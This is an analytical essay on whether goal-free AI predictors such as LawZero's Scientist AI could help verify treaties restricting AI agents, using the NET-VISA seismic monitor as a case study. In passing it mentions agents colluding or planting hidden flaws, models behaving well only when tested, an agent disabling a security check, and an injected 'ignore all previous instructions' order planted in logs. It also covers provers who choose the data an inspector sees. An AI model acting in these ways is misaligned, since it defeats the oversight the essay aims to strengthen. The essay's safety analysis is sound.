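# Using non-agentic AI to verify and enforce restrictions on AI agents

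## What would be restricted and how a predictor might help

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to pursue a goal. The leading AI companies are trying to build agents that can do almost any task a person can do. Some researchers want governments to restrict such systems because they think a capable enough agent could develop goals nobody intended and resist being switched off. As an alternative, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a predictor, an AI system that estimates how probable statements are and is not trained to bring anything about. The research organisation LawZero is developing his design, which he calls Scientist AI.

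A standing objection to this proposal is that one safe system does not stop others from building agents. A company that expects agents to earn more than predictors will build agents, and so will a government that wants a military advantage. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) themselves supply much of the evidence for this objection. They describe companies in fierce competition, countries that treat AI as a matter of national security, and a few people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity. They cite an estimate that human-level AI has a net present value of around 10 quadrillion dollars, a large sum to ask people to forgo. They concede that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger from hostile actors but cannot remove it.

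A non-agentic AI could help enforce restrictions on AI agents. If several governments agree to restrict agents, each may see a strategic benefit in secretly breaking the agreement, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. Each will therefore want a way to check the others' compliance without relying on goodwill, and AI might provide one. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists AI applications worth speeding up, including tools for verifying treaties. Some agreements would benefit every party but still fail because the parties do not trust each other to comply. AI could improve the monitoring, or serve as an arms inspector that the parties trust not to leak what it has seen.

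Forethought writes about AI systems in general. The argument for using a predictor in particular is that a verifier who uses one agent to police others has to trust that agent too. Bengio and colleagues worry that agents may collude when it serves their goals, and that an untrusted agent working on a safety project might insert flaws that its users cannot find. If someone can build a system with no goals, it would have no motive to do either.

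A predictor might also help before any inspections begin. Bengio and colleagues hope that states will agree on regulation more easily if safer systems can give them many of the benefits of AI. That may well be right, but it concerns whether states sign an agreement, while the objection is mostly about people who never sign, or who sign and cheat.

### Agents and predictors

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent, which complicates writing laws about agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, notes this lack of consensus and borrows a published definition of agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions across multiple domains, with limited external control. Bengio and colleagues start from a simpler definition, in which agents observe their environment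 and act in it to achieve goals, and a system can do this to a greater or lesser degree.

A system's degree of agency depends on three things, which *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the pillars of agency. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and learns only to match the data, has no such preference, though it acquires one if its designers give cats double weight. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning.

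Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goals to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, and that removing any one of them removes most of the danger. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has almost no way to affect the world. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

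A predictor here means any AI system, whoever builds it, that estimates the probability that a statement is true and pursues no goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Ordinary language models also compute probabilities, but theirs concern which words are likely to come next in a text. LawZero tries to make its predictor estimate whether the statement is true by training it on data that separates facts from records of what somebody claimed.

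Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new server over a weekend. An AI agent with the hospital's passwords would copy the files, try to work around any errors, perhaps by switching off a security check that blocked the transfer, and then delete the old copies. A predictor would receive the same plan as text, along with the statement "Carrying out this plan will make patient records unavailable for more than an hour," and return the probability that the statement is true, such as 0.3. Nothing would happen to the records until a person read the number and decided what to do. However, a programmer can make the predictor act much like an agent by writing a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly asks the predictor which step would best serve the goal and then carries out that step.

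### Four ways to restrict agents

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party follows agreed rules. Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing a violation once there is evidence of it. The prover is the party under inspection, and the verifier is the party that inspects. The evidence the verifier needs depends heavily on the rule.

A government could ban agentic training, which makes a model better at pursuing goals through actions. The main method is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that work. The concern is mostly about reinforcement learning on long tasks. To check compliance with such a ban, a verifier has to know which tasks the developer set, what earned a reward, and how many steps each attempt took. Counting chips is not enough, because the same chips can be used for permitted work.

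It is also hard to decide how far the ban should extend. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces some goal-directedness to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue human text, because many of the people who wrote that text were expressing goals. A ban on reinforcement learning would not address this source, but extending the ban to pre-training on human text would outlaw nearly every existing large language model.

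A cap on training compute avoids these questions. It limits the total computation used to train one model, so the verifier needs to know how many chips a developer has, how long they ran and whether several small runs were really one large one. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body that would enforce bans on large-scale training. But a cap applies equally to large predictors and large agents. Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor guarding an agent must be at least as capable as the agent, and that their predictor gets more accurate with more compute. A strict cap without an exemption could therefore prevent anyone from building the predictor meant to help enforce it.

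If a licence is required before deployment, the developer may train any model it likes but must submit the finished model for examination. The verifier has to test how the model behaves and later confirm that the model on the market is the one that passed. Testing is getting harder because, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an article in Transformer on a report about AI risks, models increasingly notice when they are being studied. A model that behaves well only during the tests would get its licence.

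Finally, a government could limit how autonomously people use models rather than restrict the models themselves, for instance by requiring a human to approve every payment. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests three dimensions to limit: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from one task to the next, how far it proceeds without asking a human, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first approach fails. These are close to what people fear about agents, but they are properties of a running system, so the verifier would need logs from live deployments, possibly in thousands of businesses. An operator could also change these properties in an afternoon by rewriting the scaffold, without changing the model.

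Compute is therefore the easiest thing to observe but reveals the least about agency, and autonomy in use, which reveals the most, is about the hardest to observe. If a predictor could narrow this gap by inferring from indirect evidence what a model or training run is for, it would give regulators options they do not have now.

### Five tasks, and which of them are questions

Verifying and enforcing any of these rules involves several tasks, and a predictor does not suit them all. One simple way to sort the tasks is by whether they come down to judging a statement. In the table, a workload is one job that runs on AI chips, such as answering a query or performing a training step.

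| Task | A statement the verifier would like judged | Could a predictor answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Locating activity | "This warehouse holds more than 10,000 AI chips." | Yes, given images, power records or sales data |
| Judging what the activity is | "This workload is reinforcement learning on long tasks." | Yes, given records of the workload |
| Protecting secrets while judging | None | No, this depends on who controls the system and what it may report |
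| Attributing a violation | "The tenant ran this job, without the landlord's knowledge." | Yes, given access logs, contracts or testimony |
| Responding | "Export controls would end this project within six months." | It could forecast the effect, but somebody else has to choose and act |

Every "yes" in the table depends on someone having collected the relevant evidence, because a predictor can only improve the conclusions drawn from it. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit for Scientist AI in general: more computing power brings its answers closer to the best estimate that the data allow, but only more or better data can reduce the remaining uncertainty. If the prover controls the records, even a perfect predictor can only give the answer best supported by what the prover chose to hand over.

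Arms control has struggled before to determine what an activity is. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a building that may also contain valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections. The article attributes part of that to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, but the nature of the equipment made the politics harder. Data centres pose a similar problem because their chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. This looks like the most promising place for a predictor, provided it can tell workloads apart when a human expert with the same records cannot.

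For the secrecy task, good predictions do nothing to guarantee success. Forethought's leak-proof inspector would be useful because it would not pass on the secrets it sees, and that guarantee has to come from the hardware, the software and the rules around the inspection. An AI system would still have one advantage over a human inspector, because it could be prevented from retaining what it saw after the inspection.

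Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could receive the authority to enforce certain treaty provisions. But a system that watches for violations and decides when to cut the power to a data centre is an agent, because it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A treaty that restricts agents would then depend on one. If the AI is to remain a predictor, people have to enforce those provisions.

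### What Bengio and colleagues proposed

The executive summary of the 2025 paper lists three uses for Scientist AI: a tool for human scientists, a guardrail that checks the actions agents propose, and an aid to safer research on more powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues regard global coordination as the only way out of the race between companies and between countries, and they list treaties among the social measures needed alongside technical safeguards. However, nowhere in the paper do they propose using Scientist AI to verify compliance with treaties. LawZero describes similar aims for its work, including guardrails and oversight for agents, scientific breakthroughs, and a better understanding of AI risks. In an invited talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio describes a monitor that rejects dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents.

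Using a predictor to enforce restrictions extends what Bengio and colleagues propose. The closest thing in their paper is the guardrail, which estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. They would also use the guardrail before deployment, to test an agent during training and flag dangerous cases, which is similar to what a licensing authority would do.

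But a developer who installs a guardrail presumably wants it to work, and can show it every action before the agent takes it. An inspector may face a prover who wants the inspection to fail and controls what the inspector sees. So a predictor could be excellent as a guardrail and still be easy to fool as an inspector.

### When a predictor makes the difference

A predictor answers the objection only if the restriction would fail without it and hold with it. Finding something useful for a predictor to do is not enough, because that is easy in almost any inspection scheme. If the restriction would hold anyway, for example, the predictor only saves money or time. A predictor could even do harm, if a verifier relies on its reassuring answers and stops looking.

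Suppose a state gains G if its secret project succeeds, and loses L if others catch it and respond in time. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of violations that a check flags, and let *r* be the chance that a flagged violation meets an effective response. On average, the state benefits from cheating as long as *d* × *r* is smaller than G / (G + L). With invented values of G = 10 and L = 5, the threshold is about 0.67. If *r* is 0.9, a predictor that raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the product from 0.45 to 0.72, and the state no longer benefits from cheating. If *r* is only 0.6, even flawless detection leaves the product at 0.6, and the state goes ahead.

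False alarms make this worse, because governments will hesitate to act on warnings from a check that often flags permitted activities, so *r* falls as *d* rises. If human-level AI is worth anything like 10 quadrillion dollars, G is so large that the threshold is close to 1 unless the penalty is also enormous. There may be no penalty large enough to deter people who would welcome the replacement of humanity. A restriction stops them only if somebody finds their project and shuts it down before it succeeds.

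## The nuclear test ban and what better detection made possible

Governments have tried to ban nuclear tests since the 1950s, and what they managed to ban has depended partly on what seismologists could detect. An AI system that pursues no goals now helps detect tests. Most of this history is over, so this is one of the few cases where we can check whether a predictor made a restriction enforceable.

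### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell them apart, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Inspections would have reassured both governments but also given each a chance to spy on the other. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but underground tests stayed legal.

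*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how later treaties narrowed this gap. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A size limit is easier to verify seismically than a full ban, because large explosions are easy to detect and only their exact size is hard to estimate. Even so, the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on further ways to measure explosions, including measurements at the test site.

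The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. Its verification system drew on concepts that, according to Daley, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing. About 300 stations now record seismic waves, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles.

The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Baker counted eight missing ratifications in 2023, and Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, which brings the total to nine (Scoop, *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*). The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty, therefore runs the stations and their data centre only provisionally (CTBTO, 2025). The treaty would also allow on-site inspections of suspicious events, but nobody can demand one until it enters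 into force.

Better detection probably helped widen the ban, since each treaty covered more than seismologists could have checked a decade or two earlier. However, by 1996 the Cold War was over and the United States and Russia had already stopped testing, so it is hard to say how much seismology contributed.

The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) notes that inadequate monitoring was one of the reasons given. Opponents of a full ban could point to cavity decoupling, setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. The technique is real, but how well it would work depends on the geology, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Daley describes how opponents could choose the assumptions that most favoured the cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult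 the operation would be. Better instruments can reduce the size of the largest explosion that somebody might hide, but they cannot settle what size is small enough for a ban to be acceptable.

### How NET-VISA finds an event

The data centre in Vienna receives many thousands of detections a day from its seismic stations, and as many as 90% of them are false. The hard part is working out which detections at different stations came from the same event. Software called Global Association, which predates the project described here, does this by grouping detections that could share an origin and then calculating where that origin was. It used to miss nearly a third of the events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of the events it reported had never happened. Analysts correct its list by hand.

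Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013), in *NET-VISA*, present a predictor for the same job. They began the project in 2009 to find the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. If *x* is a possible set of events and *y* is the set of detections, Bayes' rule gives

P(*x* | *y*) ∝ P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

The software searches for the *x* that maximizes the right-hand side. P(*x*), the prior, is how plausible a set of events is before anyone looks at the data. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that those events would produce the observed detections.

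Under the prior, events happen at random, 4.6 times an hour on average, and become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Their locations mostly follow the map of past earthquakes, but the model spreads 0.1% of the probability evenly over the globe to allow for explosions in places that have never had an earthquake.

The second part of the model covers how signals travel. For each station and each of 14 types of seismic wave, it estimates the chance of a detection given the event's magnitude, depth and distance. It also predicts when the wave should arrive, from which direction and how strongly, with a range of error learned from past records. Separate models cover noise and the smaller peaks that follow a strong wave and trigger false detections of another one. Arora and colleagues fitted these models to two and a half months of data, which included 8,313 analyst-confirmed events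 and more than a million detections.

There are far too many possible combinations to try them all, so the software improves a guess step by step:

1. It treats every detection as noise.
2. It proposes new events by working backwards from single detections, whose direction and angle of arrival suggest a rough location.
3. It assigns each detection to the event that explains it best, and tries 100 random small changes to each event's place, time and magnitude.
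4. It deletes any event with a score below 1.

The score is the ratio of the probability that the event happened and caused its detections to the probability that there was no event and the detections were noise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior contributes a factor of 1/10,000 for an explosion under a certain mountain. Two stations have detections that fit it well, and each multiplies the score by 900, which brings it to 81. A third station had a 90% chance of detecting such an explosion but recorded nothing, which multiplies the score by 0.1. The score is now 8.1, and the event stays on the list. If a fourth station with the same chance of detection also recorded nothing, the score would drop to 0.81 and the software would delete the event. Older methods typically ignore stations that recorded nothing.

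### Missed events and false ones

Arora and colleagues first compared the two systems on seven days of data containing 832 events that the analysts had confirmed. Global Association found 69.7% of them, while NET-VISA found 88.5%, missing about 60% fewer events without reporting more false ones. The gain was largest for events that left the least evidence. For magnitudes between 3 and 4, the share found rose from 66.5% to 88.0%, compared with a rise from 86.6% to 92.1% above magnitude 4.

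The data centre then ran its own evaluation, which matters more because the developers did not choose the test. It covered three ordinary months in 2012 and about a day of aftershocks from the March 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. The counts below are calculated from the totals that Arora and colleagues report.

| Test | Result | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, 7,898 confirmed events | Found | 5,921 | 6,814 |
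| | Missed | 1,977 | 1,084 |
| | Reported without a match | 6,537 | 6,761 |
| Tohoku aftershocks, 1,078 confirmed events | Found | 747 | 862 |
| | Missed | 331 | 216 |
| | Reported without a match | 461 | 14 |

In the three-month test, NET-VISA missed 45% fewer events, a smaller improvement than in the developers' own test. The number of unmatched reports hardly changed. Some of these were probably real events, because the data centre compared the reports with a list that leaves out events recorded by fewer than three of its main stations. The analysts also miss events. In the continental United States, where a denser national network provides a better record, their list contained 3.0% of the 132 known events, and NET-VISA found 14.4%.

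A prior based on past earthquakes could make the software miss a bomb test in a region with few earthquakes. This did not happen with North Korea's third test, in 2013. The test scored 821.5 on the software's logarithmic scale, and its location lowered its score by only 12.7 points. The same reduction would matter much more for a faint event, which is what a state hiding a small test would want to produce. Arora and colleagues describe an event of about magnitude 3.3, recorded at three stations, with a total score of just 16.

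### What the predictor changed

NET-VISA finds and locates events, but it does not determine whether they were bombs, which is the question the negotiators in 1963 were stuck on. Arora and colleagues suggest that the pattern in which an event radiates energy could help separate explosions from earthquakes, but their model does not include it. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) says that seismologists have mistaken nuclear tests for earthquakes, and predicts that on-site inspections will settle the ambiguous cases.

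All the analysts in Vienna have used NET-VISA since January 2018. They first review the list from Global Association, then the extra events that NET-VISA proposes. Over roughly the next three years, the number of events in their fullest list rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day. NET-VISA had not replaced the older software by 2024, although Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) had tested a version set up to run the full process. An experimental successor, SIGVISA, works on the raw signals instead of a list of detections. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* reports that it finds many more small events than existing systems with the same share of false ones, and that it cuts the average location error to a quarter. That could make inspections much less intrusive, because it would shrink the area to search to about a sixteenth.

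However, NET-VISA did not make the test ban enforceable. Diplomats finished the treaty more than a decade before the project began. The monitoring organisation's network has detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century, according to a statement published by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre. North Korea carried out all six, the last in 2017, and Global Association detected every one without NET-VISA's help. Arora and colleagues hoped that better monitoring would improve the chances of American ratification, but so far it has not. NET-VISA's real benefit is a better chance of catching a small or muffled test, though nobody knows of a case where this has mattered.

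North Korea also shows how little detection can achieve alone. It never signed the treaty, so its tests did not violate it. Other governments still knew about each test within hours and imposed sanctions, but these failed to stop the testing.

### Why inspections give secrets away

The quarrel over three or seven inspections illustrates a general problem, which Daley takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state will accept an arms agreement only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival complies. But this access may also reveal weaknesses in the inspected state that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Coe and Vaynman use this transparency–security trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. The trade-off is worst when a state cannot learn enough from outside and has to send inspectors into buildings where permitted and forbidden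 work go on side by side.

Seismic stations largely avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy. They can detect an explosion thousands of kilometres away, and their records reveal very little about the bomb's design. NET-VISA extracts more information from the same records without requiring further access to any site. This is probably the most useful thing a predictor can do for an agreement, because nobody needs to inspect an event that analysts can explain from a distance.

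Daley doubts that AI would help the inspection of data centres as much as better detection helped the test ban. Software that is good at finding a forbidden training run would also be good at inferring other things from the same data. A year of simple reports on how many chips were running might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. The inspected state also has to worry about what better software will find in the stored data ten years later, so it will hand over less. That leaves the other side more uncertain, and it asks for more access. On this argument, a better predictor could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what leaves the building, which is also the idea behind AI inspectors that keep secrets. He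 admits that nobody has shown this to work against a determined government.

Vaynman and her co-author Tristan Volpe ask why some technologies suffer from this problem more than others, and Daley uses two features from their answer: whether permitted and forbidden uses look different, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Missile silos are easy on both counts because they are large and immobile, and no business needs one. Biotechnology is hard on both because the same fermenter can make beer or a weapon.

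Like missile silos, nuclear explosions now have almost no civilian use. The Soviet Union and the United States once experimented with them for civil engineering, and needed a separate treaty to limit the size of those explosions. The 1996 treaty removed the need for separate rules by banning all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. States could accept this because hardly anyone still wanted peaceful explosions.

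AI training does worse on both features. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology. They are physical installations that need thousands of chips, a lot of power and a fragile supply chain, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, scientific research and military programmes. His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain amount of computation. A rule about agents would be harder still, because the amount of computation does not reveal whether a run trains an agent or a predictor. Governments could copy the 1996 solution and ban all large training runs, but as with a strict compute cap, they would lose the predictors too, along with most of the commercial value of AI.

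### Explosions and training runs

A state that tests a nuclear bomb underground can muffle the seismic waves, at some cost, but it cannot stop them from reaching stations in other countries. Arms control has often relied on such physical signals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The paper argues that AI has no comparable measurement, because experts do not agree on any way to examine a model and establish what it will do.

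Their argument is strongest for rules about how a model behaves. Computing does leave physical traces, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, an article about their work, suggests that inspectors could track it as they now track nuclear material. A cap on training compute resembles the threshold treaty of 1974 because both limit the size of something physical. The resemblance weakens over time because better algorithms allow developers to build a more capable model with the same amount of computation, whereas an explosion of 150 kilotons is as powerful today as it was in 1974.

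A ban on agentic training would be like a treaty that allowed nuclear explosions of any size but banned one bomb design. Seismographs could not enforce such a treaty. Heat and power use show that chips are running, and may show roughly how many, but a verifier would also need a signal that distinguishes training an agent from training a predictor. Patterns in power use or in the traffic between chips might provide one. However, the prover could try to disguise that signal, and it would have far more control over its own computers than any government has over the ground that carries seismic waves.

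NET-VISA could learn from thousands of earthquakes a month because waves from earthquakes and bombs travel through the same rock. But a similar system for detecting secret training runs would have few confirmed violations to learn from, perhaps none, and permitted runs might be a poor guide to what a cheater would do to deceive it.

False alarms would also do more harm in AI verification. In Vienna, about half of the automatic reports can be wrong without much harm, because analysts check each one against the original recordings. Governments can see the automatic lists, but they also receive a list from which the analysts have removed the mistakes they found. A verifier who suspects a secret training run, however, may be unable to check further without asking for access, which already amounts to an accusation.

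Verifiers of AI have an advantage over verifiers of a test ban because a large training run may last for months, which gives them time to notice it and intervene, while a nuclear explosion is over before anyone can detect it. But Daley points out that a discovery no longer serves as a warning if somebody has already finished and copied the model.

Monitors of the test ban could also detect tests at undeclared sites, because an explosion reveals its location. Inspectors of nuclear materials had no such signal. Baker describes how their system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones, and how Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections. A hidden data centre is more like Iraq's programme than a bomb test, so proposals for AI include searching for data centres by satellite.

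### Verification and the wish for restraint

Daley acknowledges that even perfect verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists, and his own example assumes that interest. He thinks this assumption is plausible as long as neither country expects a small lead in AI to last. If a lead could become permanent, the leading country would lose by giving its rival any warning, so it would have no reason to accept monitoring, however good.

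The test ban had an advantage that a restriction on agents may lack, because the United States mostly no longer needed to test. By the 1990s it had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and could keep its weapons without further ones. Under a restriction on agents, the companies and governments that lead in AI would have to forgo capabilities they hope to gain next.

A comparison of 31 arms control agreements partly supports Daley's view. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on how thorough its verification rules are, including how much access inspectors get and whether a state can refuse them. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, while the Open Skies treaty, which lets states fly over each other's territory, scored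 36.47. Wan and colleagues explain the exceptions by the politics of the negotiations. The highest scores, up to 58.69, went mostly to agreements between Washington and Moscow, where both sides were equally keen and able to insist on strict checks. Wan and colleagues chose how to weight the rules themselves, and the score measures what a treaty provides for rather than how many cheaters it would catch. Still, the low score for the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that states do not always get the verification that the danger calls for.

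Baker is more hopeful. He finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and that all grew out of weaker ones. For rules on large training runs, he thinks methods built into chips could reduce the difficulties to a level that states have handled before, if preparations start early. He does not claim the same for rules about agency, but his advice to prepare early also applies to predictors. The Group of Scientific Experts began its work long before a comprehensive ban was politically possible, so when governments wanted one, they had a tested design to put in the treaty. Daley wants similar trials for AI, run by laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists, but in short cycles, because he does not expect to have another twenty years.

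## LawZero's Scientist AI and whether its answers could be trusted

When an inspector asks a predictor whether a developer has secretly trained an agent, the answer could lead to sanctions or the closure of a data centre. If the predictor preferred one outcome, it could skew its probabilities to bring it about, perhaps without anyone noticing. So an enforcement body needs good reason to believe that its predictor does not prefer one outcome over another.

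LawZero attributes such stakes to training. Companies train chatbots to please their users, so the chatbots learn to choose answers for their effect. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train a predictor without this pressure and try to prove that the predictor would be safe.

### How Scientist AI would reach an answer

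Training begins by sorting every record into facts and communication acts. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven mathematical statements. Everything else is a communication act, which records that somebody said something, with the source and the date. If a developer reports that a cluster of chips only answers customers' queries, the record would be "The developer stated on 3 March that this cluster only answers customers' queries", which is true even if the developer lied.

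The predictor also has to estimate whether the claim itself is true. When a record contains a claim, training treats the claim's truth as a separate unknown that might explain why somebody made it. One unknown fact can explain many records. If the cluster really trains agents, that could account for its power use, the developer's purchases and some odd wording in the report. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor such explanations because they are shorter than a separate explanation for each record. They hope the predictor will then learn from human writing without imitating the people who wrote it.

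Sorting the data this way may also help against a developer who plants text in its logs, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and report compliance. Scientist AI would only learn that the log contains those words, whereas a chatbot might obey them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection, but their safety argument doesn't cover deliberately misleading queries.

To answer a question, the predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the data. In simplified form,

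P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*W* | *x*, *D*) × P(*y* | *W*, *x*, *D*)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, *D* is the training data and each *W* is a hypothesis about what causes what. Each hypothesis gives a probability for *y*, and the hypotheses that best explain the evidence count most. The prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions. There are too many possible hypotheses to add up, so a component called the Explainer proposes a few relevant ones, the predictor estimates their probabilities, and the software averages over several such samples. Inspectors could read the Explainer's proposals to see what the answer is based on.

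Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, as long as those answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of hypotheses it can consider, and never on the answers' effects.

### Ten days of logs

Suppose an agreement bans reinforcement learning on tasks of more than 100 steps, and inspectors want to know whether a certain cluster broke this rule during the last 90 days. They receive logs for ten of those days. The suspicious pattern would be chips generating very long outputs for hours and then updating the model, and it appears on none of the ten days. The numbers are invented.

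| What the cluster was doing | Probability before the logs | Chance of a day without the pattern | Chance of ten such days | Probability after the logs | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' queries | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.748 | 0 |
| Training on short tasks | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.248 | 0.1 |
| Training an agent | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 1 |

Training on short tasks carries a small chance of a violation because some may have run over the limit. Before the logs arrive, the probability of a violation is 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1, or 13%. Afterwards it is 0.248 × 0.1 + 0.004, or about 3%.

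This calculation assumes that the inspectors drew the ten days at random. If the developer chose them instead, ten clean days would be equally likely under every explanation, because even a cluster that trains an agent has about 63 days in 90 without the pattern, and the developer could easily pick ten of those. The probability of a violation would then go back to 13%. Insisting on choosing the days may also be evidence. If 90% of developers who train agents would insist, compared with 30% of the others, who want to protect trade secrets, the probability rises to about 28%.

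So the same ten files can support an answer of 3%, 13% or 28%. A predictor with false information about who chose the days would report 3% and still be honest by the definition above. Scientist AI could in principle allow for selection, because its mathematical model includes variables that represent which facts ended up in the data. However, Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has chosen the data to mislead, and they leave attacks of this kind out of their analysis. They think it would be difficult to choose data so that the predictor's answers cause a particular harm, and very unlikely to happen by accident. That may be reasonable for a huge training set, but a developer under inspection has an obvious motive to mislead and only needs to hide one fact. Separating claims from facts lets the predictor assign a low probability to a false statement, but it doesn't help when a log is missing,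 because there is no statement to assess.

The remedy has to come from the inspection rules. An agreement could list in advance which logs must exist and let inspectors randomly select which days to check. A missing log would count as evidence, much as a station that detects nothing does for NET-VISA. In this example, if the logs were genuine and the days were selected at random, there would be a 97% chance that the inspected logs of a developer training an agent would show the pattern at least once.

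Random draws would also help governments that distrust each other to different degrees reach similar estimates. Suppose a more suspicious government starts with a probability of 0.5 that the cluster trains an agent, 0.2 for short tasks and 0.3 for customers' queries. It puts the chance of a violation at 52%, while the first government puts it at 13%. After ten clean days, the two estimates fall to about 6% and 3% if the days were drawn at random, but stay at 52% and 13% if the developer picked them. Bengio and colleagues want a neutral prior, but rival governments could still argue about which prior is neutral and whose documents belong in the training data.

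### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero uses the example of a footballer to show why a predictor shouldn't have a stake in the outcome. The footballer plays for Brazil and has to predict the World Cup, so he can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A predictor in an inspectorate might also be able to make its forecasts come true. If it forecast that a laboratory would leave the agreement within a year, governments could read the forecast and punish the laboratory, driving it to leave. If engineers later rewarded the predictor for being right, they would be rewarding it for causing the outcome.

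Consequence invariance rules out such rewards. Training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor for the actual, expected or desired effects of its answers. The rule covers the objective, the way the network updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. Engineers fix the dataset before training begins, so later events can only enter the data for another training run. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as nobody grades it on whether those effects are welcome.

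The formal definition uses an imaginary shuffle, σ, that rearranges possible futures without touching the past or changing any prior probabilities. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such shuffle. In words, if two futures are interchangeable under the prior, the predictor has to treat them alike. A real predictor will make lopsided errors and fail this test, so Bengio and colleagues only require that the training process treats shuffled and unshuffled predictors alike.

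Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast affects the chance of a step to the right, which stays between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor with a hidden goal might use its forecasts to steer the counter to +5 and hold it there. Swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls towards +5 on one side must pull equally towards −5 on the other. It cannot hold the counter at +5, but it could still hold it at 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

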